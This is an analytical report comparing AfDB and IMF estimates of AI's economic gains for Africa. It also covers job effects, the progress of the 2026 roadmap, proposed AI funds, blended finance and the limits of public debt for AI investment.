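To estimate the gain in GDP, the team assumed that businesses would respond to higher productivity by investing more, which roughly doubles the effect from 0.2% to 0.4%. Some accounts mistakenly give the productivity figure of 0.2% as the gain in GDP, including an IMF article republished as Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI* (2026) and Nairametrics' *IMF* (2026). The latter adds that the paper's lead author called the gain negligible, which is also true of a 0.4% gain.

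The 4% comes from a second scenario with three changes:

| Step | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Current conditions | 0.2 points |
| AI useful in more kinds of work | + 0.3 |
| Adoption rises to about 40% | + 0.8 |
| Much larger gains in agriculture | + 0.8 |
| Total | 2.1 points |

Extra investment adds another 1.9 points, for a total of 4.0% of GDP. Agriculture matters so much here because it employs about half the workforce and typical crop yields in the region are a quarter to a third of what the land could produce.

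Schindler and colleagues say this scenario is possible if governments act, but some of the conditions look very hard to meet in ten years. About 570 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. Some 35 million gain access each year, but because the population is growing, the number without it falls by only 5 million. At that rate, connecting everyone would take more than a century. Only 9% of young people in the region go on to higher education, compared with about 40% worldwide.

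Mobile phones spread quickly through countries where landlines and power lines never had, and people could use AI by voice or text over the same networks. AI adoption could therefore reach 40% before the grid reaches every village, although offices and factories do need steady power.

Firms need reliable electricity whether or not they use AI. In surveys, 78% of firms in the region report routine power cuts, with average losses of 8.4% of annual sales. Comparing these losses with the 4% gain from AI suggests that reliable electricity could be worth more to many businesses than AI, although lost sales at surveyed firms are not the same as lost GDP. Justifying power lines mainly by their benefits for AI would be a mistake.

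### Both estimates on one scale

The AfDB puts $1 trillion at close to a third of Africa's current output, which implies that output is about $3.1 trillion. If that grows 4.5% a year for ten years:

$3.1 trillion × 1.045¹⁰ = $4.81 trillion

$1 trillion ÷ $4.81 trillion = 21%

Reaching $5.81 trillion instead of $4.81 trillion would take growth of 6.5% a year, or 2.0 points more than the baseline. The same arithmetic works for the other scenarios:

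| Scenario | Extra GDP after ten years | Extra growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| AfDB, full roadmap | 21% | 2.0 points |
| AfDB, pilots that never grow | 5% | 0.5 points |
| IMF, high adoption | 4% | 0.4 points |
| IMF, current conditions | 0.4% | 0.04 points |

The AfDB's pessimistic scenario projects larger gains than the IMF team's optimistic one, so the two forecasters must disagree about more than how well African governments will perform.

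The 4.5% baseline seems reasonable. It matches the AfDB figures for 2025 and 2027 that Camara reported. The World Bank's 2025 growth figure for sub-Saharan Africa is slightly lower, at 4.1%, according to Polity's *World Bank raises Africa's 2026 growth forecast, urges AI investments* (2026). *Combined scenario*, by the South African forecasting group ISS African Futures, projects that the continent's economy will grow 139% over two decades on its current path, or about 4.5% a year.

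The AfDB study's baseline has African economies growing from $3.1 trillion to $4.23 trillion in ten years. That is about 3.2% a year, below the 4.5% the AfDB now forecasts. If growth stayed at 4.5%, African economies would get more than halfway from the baseline to the study's AI scenario without any help from AI. It will therefore be hard to tell in 2035 whether the extra $1 trillion came from AI or from ordinary growth.

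ISS African Futures also models a broad development push in which the economy grows 233% over two decades, or about 6.2% a year. On the AfDB's full roadmap, AI would have to lift annual growth to 6.5%, slightly more than this entire push does, and in half the time.

The region's record with earlier technologies is also discouraging. Average labour productivity in sub-Saharan Africa barely changed between 1991 and 2024, according to an earlier IMF finding reported in Finance in Africa's *New report exposes sub-Saharan Africa’s three decade productivity stagnation*. Economies grew mostly because more people were working. Mobile phones and the internet both arrived during those years without changing this pattern, although a new technology can do so.

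The percentages in the table are not perfectly comparable. The AfDB estimate covers the whole continent, while the IMF estimate leaves out North Africa, where more people have electricity and internet access. "Up to $1 trillion" is the top of a range, and the IMF's 4% also depends on reforms that may not happen.

The two studies may also use dollars from different years. The AfDB's baseline is in 2015 dollars, but the published summaries don't give the price year for the $25 trillion. If it is in 2025 dollars, Africa's share would be worth about $750 billion in 2015 prices, and the study's uplift would fall from 24% to 18%.

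### Why the estimates are so far apart

Most of the gap comes from the AfDB study's assumption that AI will add $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035. If Africa's GDP of $3.1 trillion is just under 3% of the world's, world GDP is about $107 trillion. With growth of 3% a year it would reach about $144 trillion in 2035, so the study assumes that AI will make the world about 17% richer. The IMF team's method gives Europe a productivity gain of about 1% over a decade, or perhaps 2% of GDP once investment is included.

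If the global gain were 2%, or $2.9 trillion, Africa's "fair share" of 4% would be about $115 billion, or 2.4% of its GDP in 2035. That is less than in the IMF team's high scenario. The AfDB is much more optimistic than the IMF team about AI, but no more optimistic about Africa's ability to keep up with other regions.

The choice of estimate therefore depends on how much AI will raise productivity, a question that has little to do with Africa and on which economists disagree widely. Acemoglu found that AI would raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same approach with more optimistic inputs and got up to 6%. The approach multiplies three uncertain numbers, so modest disagreement about each produces a very wide range of estimates.

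### Whether either estimate allows for faster AI progress

The IMF paper came out in July 2026, but it uses adoption data from 2025 and an exposure index from 2021, before ChatGPT, that was updated in 2023. Schindler and colleagues acknowledge that the usual estimate of a 30% saving may be out of date, since newer studies find gains of almost 60% for programmers. But their high scenario doesn't appear to assume a larger saving outside agriculture. Even the newer studies are probably out of date, because AI agents can finish a day's programming on their own.

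Because the method multiplies its inputs, the effect of better AI can be roughly estimated. If savings doubled to 60%, the gain in the high scenario would rise from 4% to about 8% of GDP. If adoption also doubled, from 40% to 80%, the gain would reach about 16%, which is very large but still below the AfDB's 21%.

Under current conditions, doubling the savings would raise the gain only from 0.4% to 0.8%. A better model doesn't help an office without power or a farmer without a phone. Faster progress at AI companies therefore makes adoption more valuable and widens the gap between countries that can use the technology and those that can't.

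The IMF team's calculation, which is based on today's tasks, also leaves out new products, new kinds of work and faster scientific discovery, which could be among AI's most important effects. For example, a malaria vaccine designed with AI in Boston could raise African incomes more than chatbots would, but the calculation would not include it.

The AfDB's $25 trillion estimate may already be based on rapid AI progress. It has no published model, so readers can't tell how much progress it is based on or revise it as AI improves. The estimate could be right, or even too low, but the study gives little reason to expect that.

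### Jobs lost and jobs created

The IMF team estimates that about 13% of jobs in sub-Saharan Africa are at significant risk of replacement by AI, while almost 10% would benefit. The region has roughly 450 million workers, so AI could largely do the work of nearly 60 million people. Far fewer would lose their jobs at today's level of adoption. If employers with 9% of the at-risk jobs adopted AI and replaced everyone they could, about 5 million people would be out of work. At 40% adoption, it would be about 23 million.

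Many of these people are clerks and service workers in cities. Their jobs are a small share of total employment, but they are often formal jobs with a regular wage, which are scarce in most African countries. A bank clerk who loses such a job may end up in informal work, such as selling phone credit at the roadside.

The IMF team's formula doesn't subtract that loss. When the bank replaces the clerk, the formula counts the saving as higher productivity and holds everything else in the economy constant. Schindler and colleagues discuss job losses, retraining and inequality at length but don't include them in the estimate.

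The team does estimate the size of one related effect. As AI makes some industries more efficient, their prices fall, and a larger share of the economy ends up in industries that AI barely helps, so average productivity rises more slowly. In a separate model, this lowers productivity growth by about 0.1 points a year, which the team considers small. Over ten years that adds up to about a full point, nearly half of the 2.1 points in the high scenario. The two models use different assumptions, so one can't simply subtract one figure from the other, but the effect is large enough to matter.

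Outsourced services are a bigger omission. Companies in Europe and North America pay people in South Africa, Kenya, Egypt and elsewhere to answer calls and process documents. Suppose a British retailer spends $10 million a year on a call centre in Cape Town, then replaces it with an AI system that costs $2 million. The retailer saves $8 million a year, and South Africa loses $10 million in exports. The IMF team's method would record no effect in South Africa, because it counts only AI that is adopted there. For countries that hoped to grow by selling office work abroad, lost exports could cancel out much of the gain from AI.

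AI could also have the opposite effect. A small firm in Accra that uses AI to write better English and software may win foreign clients it couldn't have served before. Which effect is larger depends on whether customers want cheap labour or finished work, and firms that sell cheap labour look much more vulnerable.

The AfDB study projects 35 million to 40 million net new digital jobs by 2035, according to African Leadership Magazine's *AI and Africa*. "Net" presumably means jobs created minus jobs lost, but the published summaries give no figure for the losses. The IMF team expects up to 15 million people a year to enter the sub-Saharan workforce by 2030, or about 150 million in a decade, so 40 million jobs would employ roughly a quarter of them. The AfDB study also mentions bringing 300 million young people into the workforce, but the summaries don't explain where the 260 million without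 one of these digital jobs would work.

Its tax projection is easier to believe. Balogun, a technology journalist at the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, reports that governments could collect an extra $150 billion a year. That is 15% of the projected $1 trillion GDP gain, close to the share of GDP that African governments collect in tax now. The extra revenue would still depend on the size of that gain.

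### Small gains now and large ones by 2035

The AfDB projects $1 trillion in gains from AI by 2035. This is consistent with its warning that Africa gains little from the AI investment boom, because the warning is mainly about earning money from building AI, while the projected gains would come from using it on farms and in shops and clinics.

The AfDB's roadmap has three phases: "ignition" from 2025 to 2027, "consolidation" from 2028 to 2031, and "scale" from 2032 to 2035. On that schedule, large gains in 2026 would be surprising.

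But the later the gains start, the faster Africa would have to grow. The AfDB forecasts slightly slower growth in 2027 than in 2026, so there is no sign of an AI acceleration by then. Growth would need to average 7.0% a year for eight years if the full 21% gain came between 2028 and 2035, or 9.6% a year for four years if it came only in the "scale" phase. China has grown that fast, but Africa's 54 economies together never have.

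### What has happened to the 2026 milestones

The AfDB study listed things that governments, lenders and companies should finish by December 2026. Ousmane Fall, the AfDB director who has also urged countries to stop exporting raw minerals, said when the study came out that Africa's challenge was now "doing it on time". With less than a month left, the record is thin:

| Due by December 2026 | Closest progress so far |
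|---|---|
| Start building two "Data Embassies", shared regional sites with AI chips | No confirmed start; Cassava's private site in Cape Town has about 2,000 chips |
| Create a pool of chip time for African users, ideally about 50 million hours | No confirmed pool |
| Adopt continent-wide rules for data and trustworthy AI | An African Union strategy from 2024; about a dozen sub-Saharan countries had drafted national strategies by early 2026 |
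| Raise the first $4 billion for an AI fund | The AI 10 Billion Initiative, a financing plan; no confirmed $4 billion close |
| Certify 5,000 machine-learning engineers | No published count |

The target of 50 million hours of chip time shows how large some of these ambitions were. The Cape Town site's 2,000 chips, running day and night, provide about 17.5 million hours a year. The site would need nearly three years to meet the target, and paying customers already use all of its capacity. The study called the 50 million hours a stretch target. It also gave Africa 22 points out of 100 for computing, its lowest score on any of the five conditions.

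For funding, the AfDB can point to the AI 10 Billion Initiative, which TechAfrica News (2026) describes as guided by the study. Google's *A New Blueprint to empower Africa’s next generation of AI builders* announces $2.25 million for UN agencies and a statistics partnership to create a shared collection of African public data. Divided equally among 54 countries, this would be about $42,000 each, which might pay for one or two statisticians for a year. The roadmap calls for 60 national and regional data catalogues by 2030.

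Some of these targets may not matter much. A country can use a crop-disease app without a "Data Embassy", and the field trials that worked best in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria didn't depend on one. The study's warning that delay beyond 2030 could lock Africa out seems overstated for countries that mainly want to use AI, since the tools get cheaper and better every year and latecomers can buy them. Delay would hurt more in electricity and schooling, where a project started in 2027 may not bring benefits until the 2030s.

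The AfDB's "Status Quo Drift" scenario, with many pilot projects but few that grow, looks the most like 2026. The study estimates a gain of $250 billion by 2035 in this scenario, but only if AI adds $25 trillion to the world economy. Under the IMF team's assumptions for current conditions, an economy of $4.81 trillion would gain about $19 billion.

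## Who would pay for AI investment in Africa

Most of the money that politicians and lenders have announced for AI in Africa has yet to be raised. The AfDB helps run the most developed plan, and the bank's former president has proposed a larger one.

### The AI 10 Billion Initiative

The AfDB and the UNDP launched the AI 10 Billion Initiative at a forum in Nairobi in February 2026. They aim to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 for data infrastructure, skills, policy work and new businesses (African Development Bank, 2026). Mobilising money means getting it invested, whoever provides it, so the AfDB was not offering $10 billion of its own. The organisers' summary of the forum, *Nairobi AI Forum 2026* (Embassy of Italy in Nairobi, 2026), lists the event as a "Co-Design Launch", which suggests the partners were still working out what the initiative would do.

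Eight months later, the AfDB and the UNDP were still preparing the initiative. A UNDP delegation visited the AfDB's headquarters in Abidjan from 5 to 7 October to move it "from launch to delivery", according to the UNDP. The two organisations now speak of $1 billion a year over ten years. They plan to start with five countries and reach twenty by the end of 2027. In each country they would study where AI could raise productivity, prepare projects for financing, and bring in governments and investors to fund them.

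Their examples are spoken advice for farmers in their own languages, payment and credit tools for market traders, maintenance systems for factories, and software that helps clinic staff make decisions. These are much closer to the World Bank's "small AI" than to Cassava's data centres.

In the October announcement, the partners did not name the five countries or say how much money had already been committed. They invited governments, development lenders, private investors and philanthropies to join. Work in each country begins with a study, and preparing a project for investors often takes a year or more, so $1 billion a year looks unlikely before 2028. The ten-month roadshow to find partners, which the AfDB promised in February, should be ending about now. A list of who signed up, and for how much, would be the best evidence of progress.

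It is also unclear whose money will count toward the $1 billion a year that the UNDP writes of "orchestrating". The total could include investments that companies would have made anyway. Cassava, for example, is trying to raise up to $1 billion for chips. If the AfDB contributed $20 million and counted the full $1 billion, it could report that it had met the target for a whole year.

### Why the job target fell from 40 million to 25 million

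In February the AfDB said the initiative would unlock up to 40 million jobs by 2035. The Italian embassy's summary of the same forum gives the figure as 45 million. By October the figure was 25 million, and neither partner explained the change in its announcement.

The 40 million probably comes from the AfDB's 2025 study, which projected 35 million to 40 million net new digital jobs across the continent. If so, the AfDB first credited one initiative with every digital job that AI might bring to Africa. The October wording, that the initiative "can contribute to" 25 million jobs, is more careful. The 25 million might also cover only the study's five priority sectors, which account for 58% of its projected GDP gain, because 58% of 40 million is about 23 million. That is a guess, and the partners may have used a new model.

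Neither target is believable as a count of the jobs $10 billion would create, since that comes to $400 a job for 25 million jobs and $250 for 40 million. The economist David McKenzie found that a Nigerian business-plan competition, which gave its winners about $50,000 each, created jobs at a cost of about $8,500 each, a good result for this kind of programme. At that cost, $10 billion would create about 1.2 million jobs. An AI service can reach far more people per dollar than a grant to one business, but it doesn't add a job when it gives better advice to a farmer who already has one.

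### Adesina's proposal

Akinwumi Adesina, president of the AfDB from 2015 to 2025, wants a $10 billion African AI Frontier Technology Fund. *Former AfDB President Adesina Proposes $10bn To Fund Africa’s AI Technology* (Odoh, 2026) reported the proposal on 4 November, after his keynote speech to an Oxford Global Think Tank conference. The fund would anchor a wider effort to raise $50 billion over ten years for science, technology and industry. An anchor investor commits early so that others feel safer investing, and each dollar from the fund would have to attract four more to reach that total.

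The fund has no known backers so far. In October, Adesina urged African countries to invest in home-grown technology and advanced computing (Babatunde, 2026, *Adesina*), which suggests what the fund might buy. If the whole $10 billion went on data centres, at $42 million a megawatt for chips and buildings, it would pay for about 240 megawatts. That would add more than half to the 410 megawatts that Africa's data centres had in 2025, provided someone could supply the electricity.

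The AfDB's capital grew from $93 billion to $318 billion while Adesina was president, according to Daily News' *Ex AfDB Chief hails East African innovation receiving lifetime honour*, but member states have paid in less than a tenth of that. The rest is callable capital, which they would have to provide only if the AfDB could not repay its lenders. A new AI fund would need cash. Adesina would probably seek it from large investors rather than aid agencies, since he has been promoting African infrastructure to investors with the words "This is not aid" and "This is alpha", a financier's term for returns above the market's.

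### Money committed and money still to be raised

African leaders have announced AI funds of this size before. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, participants announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund, to be financed by governments, companies and philanthropies, according to *Africa plans to establish a $60 billion AI fund* (Khoza, 2025). That same month, the AfDB and the African Union were setting up a smaller fund for education, science and technology, including AI, according to *African Development Bank, AU Partner to Launch $300 Million Innovation Fund* (Blessing, 2025). It is unclear how much either fund has raised since.

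Firmer commitments are much smaller. The United Arab Emirates committed $1 billion to African AI at the G20 summit in November 2025, according to Amonimo's *UAE Commits $1 Billion to Transform Africa’s AI Infrastructure at G20 Summit* (2025). The board of the Africa Finance Corporation, an infrastructure lender, has approved up to $100 million for funds that invest in African technology companies, not all of which work on AI, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *AFC commits US$100m to accelerate Africa’s digital industrialisation*. A start-up programme announced in Nairobi has €50 million in initial funding.

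The Nairobi forum also produced a commitment from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft to provide 1.5 million chip hours to 130 African innovators. At the world average price of $7.32 an hour, that is worth about $11 million. Each innovator would get an average of about 11,500 hours, enough to run an eight-chip server for two months. A small team could do a lot with that, but the total is only 3% of the 50 million hours in the AfDB's roadmap.

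The four plans that still need funding (AI 10 Billion, Adesina's $50 billion, the Kigali fund and the African Union fund) total about $120 billion. Commitments, which may not all be paid, come to roughly $1.2 billion, or 1% of that. Some of the plans may overlap, and private companies are spending their own money, but the gap is still large after allowing for both.

### How a development bank draws in private money

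Callable capital lets a development bank offer loans on terms that a private bank can't. Because dozens of governments back the AfDB, investors lend to it at low interest rates, and it can pass some of the benefit on to its borrowers.

The simplest way to pay for AI investment is a loan. Renting out an AI chip costs an African operator about $4.33 an hour if the operator borrows at 15%, finds customers for half the hours and uses the chip for five years. If the AfDB lent the money at 8%, the cost would fall to $3.67. Finding customers for all the hours would cut the cost much further, to $2.28, even if the operator still borrowed at 15%.

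A development bank can also buy shares in a company, known as equity. A start-up then has no fixed repayments to make, and the bank shares in the profit if the company succeeds and loses its money if it fails. Equity suits early trials better than loans do, because a company testing its first product usually has no income to repay a loan. The AfDB plans to use both equity and debt in the AI 10 Billion Initiative.

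When the development bank guarantees a loan, it promises to repay some or all of a private lender's money if the borrower can't. Suppose a Kenyan bank lends $40 million to a data centre and the AfDB guarantees half of it for a fee. The AfDB pays $20 million if the data centre fails and the lender recovers nothing, but pays nothing if the project succeeds.

First-loss capital protects other investors by absorbing losses before they do. Suppose a fund lends $100 million to African AI companies, with $20 million from the AfDB and $80 million from pension funds. The AfDB agrees to absorb the first $20 million of losses.

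| Fund's losses | AfDB loses | Pension funds lose | Pension funds' loss if both shared losses in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | Nothing | $8 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | Nothing | $16 million |
| $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | $32 million |

A pension fund that would refuse a likely loss of $16 million might accept this arrangement. But because the public lender takes the worst of the risk, private investors have less reason to check the borrowers carefully. The AfDB may also subsidise loans that those investors would have made anyway.

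In this example, $1 of public money attracts $4 of private money, the same ratio that Adesina's plan needs. Actual results are usually much weaker. The African Development Bank associates each additional dollar of public investment with about $1.40 of private investment. That is a correlation, and governments may invest most where companies already want to. Samantha Attridge and Lars Engen (2019), in *Blended Finance in the Poorest Countries*, found that $1 from development lenders mobilised $0.75 of private money on average and only $0.37 in low-income countries. The ratio determines how much of the AI 10 Billion Initiative's target would have to come from public lenders and governments:

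| Private money per public dollar | Public money needed to reach $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $4.00 | $2.0 billion |
| $1.40 | $4.2 billion |
| $0.75 | $5.7 billion |
| $0.37 | $7.3 billion |

At the lowest of these ratios, Adesina's $10 billion anchor would attract $3.7 billion, not $40 billion.

A payment tool for traders or a maintenance system for a factory can charge its users, but a public clinic or a farmer with half a hectare can pay very little. Private investors would need a ministry to pay on these users' behalf. This is a serious weakness in any plan that relies mainly on private money, because some of the best evidence for small AI comes from schools and clinics. These uses need grants or government funding, however the private finance is structured.

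### How far $1 billion a year would go

Alphabet, Google's parent company, is expected to spend close to $190 billion a year on AI infrastructure, or about $520 million a day, according to Chambers, a publisher of guides to lawyers. At that rate, Alphabet would match the AI 10 Billion Initiative's annual target in about two days and its ten-year total in about 19. A year of Adesina's wider plan, at $5 billion, would equal about ten days of Alphabet's spending.

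No African fund could compete with that by building the same things. But Africans can use much of what Alphabet builds without paying for the data centres themselves, so the comparison mainly rules out a race to build frontier models. What $1 billion can achieve depends heavily on what it buys:

| Use | What $1 billion would buy |
|---|---|
| AI computing | About 24 megawatts of chips and buildings |
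| Rori, the maths tutor | A year's running costs for 200 million pupils |
| Electricity | Connections for 2 million homes, at an assumed $500 each |

The tutoring figure leaves out phones and supervision, and the electricity figure leaves out new power stations and long-distance lines. Even so, a sum that is very small by the standards of the data-centre business could pay for cheap software across Africa.

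The sum is tiny next to Africa's other needs. In May the AfDB estimated that the continent needs more than $1.3 trillion a year on top of what governments and investors already spend to meet the UN's development goals, which cover poverty, health, schooling, energy and much else. That shortfall equals about 42% of Africa's GDP. The AI 10 Billion Initiative would supply 0.08% of the shortfall, and Adesina's $5 billion a year would supply 0.4%.

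The AfDB argues that Africa could find the money through reforms worth up to $1.43 trillion a year. It expects $469 billion of this, about 15% of GDP, to come from higher taxes and other public revenue. African governments would have to roughly double what they now collect in tax, which they won't do soon. The AfDB also sees savings of about $299 billion a year from more efficient public investment. Achieving even 1% of those savings would free about $3 billion, three times the initiative's annual target.

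Pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are another possible source. They manage about $4 trillion, according to the AfDB, and have put less than 2.7% of it into African infrastructure and productive businesses. Moving another 0.1% would add $4 billion. This supports the UNDP's argument that the capital for AI already exists and "needs a shared focus", but investors also need high enough returns. If a government's bonds pay 13%, a local pension fund has little reason to put savings into an untested AI company unless it expects to earn a good deal more.

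### The limits of public debt

The high interest that attracts pension funds to government bonds burdens the governments that pay it. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, found that African governments in the early 2020s spent about $70 a person each year on interest, compared with $60 on education and $39 on health. Camara (2026) reported in *la BAD prévoit 4,6 % de croissance en 2026* that the AfDB now sees 22 countries at risk of debt distress. These governments can't safely borrow much, especially for AI.

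Suppose a government borrows $100 million at 10% to buy AI chips and repays the loan in ten equal annual instalments of about $16.3 million. The chips last about five years, after which the government still owes five payments, or $81 million, for equipment it has probably replaced. If it collects 15% of GDP in tax, the project would have to raise GDP by about $108 million a year to cover the instalments, and very few investments add more than their whole cost to the economy every year.

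A government can reasonably fund something that doesn't recover its cost in tax, as it does with most schools. It may also earn fees from a data centre or save money in its own offices. But the example shows why chips are a poor use of expensive long-term debt and a power line that lasts 40 years is a better one.

A government can sign a guarantee without borrowing, but if the project fails, the guarantee becomes a debt, probably at a bad time. Kenyan officials were right to worry about this when Microsoft and G42 asked for guaranteed payments.

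The AfDB can help the poorest countries through the African Development Fund, which provides grants and cheap loans. Countries at high risk of debt distress usually get grants, which don't add to their debts. But the fund limits each country's allocation, so a grant for an AI project leaves less for roads, water or electricity.

The other 32 African countries have more room to spend, though not always much more. The AfDB expects the average budget deficit to be 4.3% of GDP this year. A government that already borrows to cover its ordinary spending has to raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow more to pay for AI.

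### Whether AI spending should wait

The need for electricity is the best argument for delaying AI investment. The number of people without power in sub-Saharan Africa falls by only about 5 million a year. Connecting another 2 million homes annually, with five people in each, would reach 10 million more people and triple that pace. Those homes could then charge phones, run fridges and light a room for homework, whether or not AI proves useful. Most AI tools also need electricity, so it makes sense to fund power connections first.

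Critics raised a similar objection to the $60 billion Kigali fund. One speaker quoted by allAfrica wanted African countries to "go back to the drawing board and build a strong foundation for connectivity". The World Bank also advises starting with small AI, which would leave the most expensive projects for later.

Adesina and others reply that a late start would leave Africa dependent on foreign technology. Speakers at an AI and robotics conference warned that this dependence could be permanent unless Africa urgently develops its own models and infrastructure, according to allAfrica's *Africa Risks Economic Dependence Without Home-Grown Ai Technologies, Experts Warn* (2026). Dependence is a real danger, but the sums on offer would do little to remove it, because even a country with its own data centres would still depend on Nvidia's chips.

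Delay does more harm to skills. A child who leaves school in 2028 unable to read gets little benefit from a better tutor in 2032, and engineers and civil servants need years of practice to learn which tools work. Adesina makes part of this argument. In October he called for investment in education and health care along with technology, and said that what matters about Africa's people is "what they will be able to do", not how many there are, according to allAfrica's *Adesina Warns Africa Against Ai Dependence* (2026).

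Waiting would free only some of the money for other uses. A government can't pay teachers with chip hours donated by Microsoft, and an investor who wants shares in a software company won't necessarily finance a rural power line instead. A minister can choose between an AI project and a school mainly when the money comes from taxes, grants or public borrowing.

Waiting for prices to fall saves much more on hardware than on software. A ministry that waits a year for a cheaper version of Rori can save at most $5 a pupil, which isn't worth the delay if the tool works and the school has phones and power. If new chips do a third more work per dollar each year, a government that delays a $32 million hardware purchase by a year can get the same computing for $24 million. It should wait unless it has users ready now, and a heavily indebted government would do better to rent.
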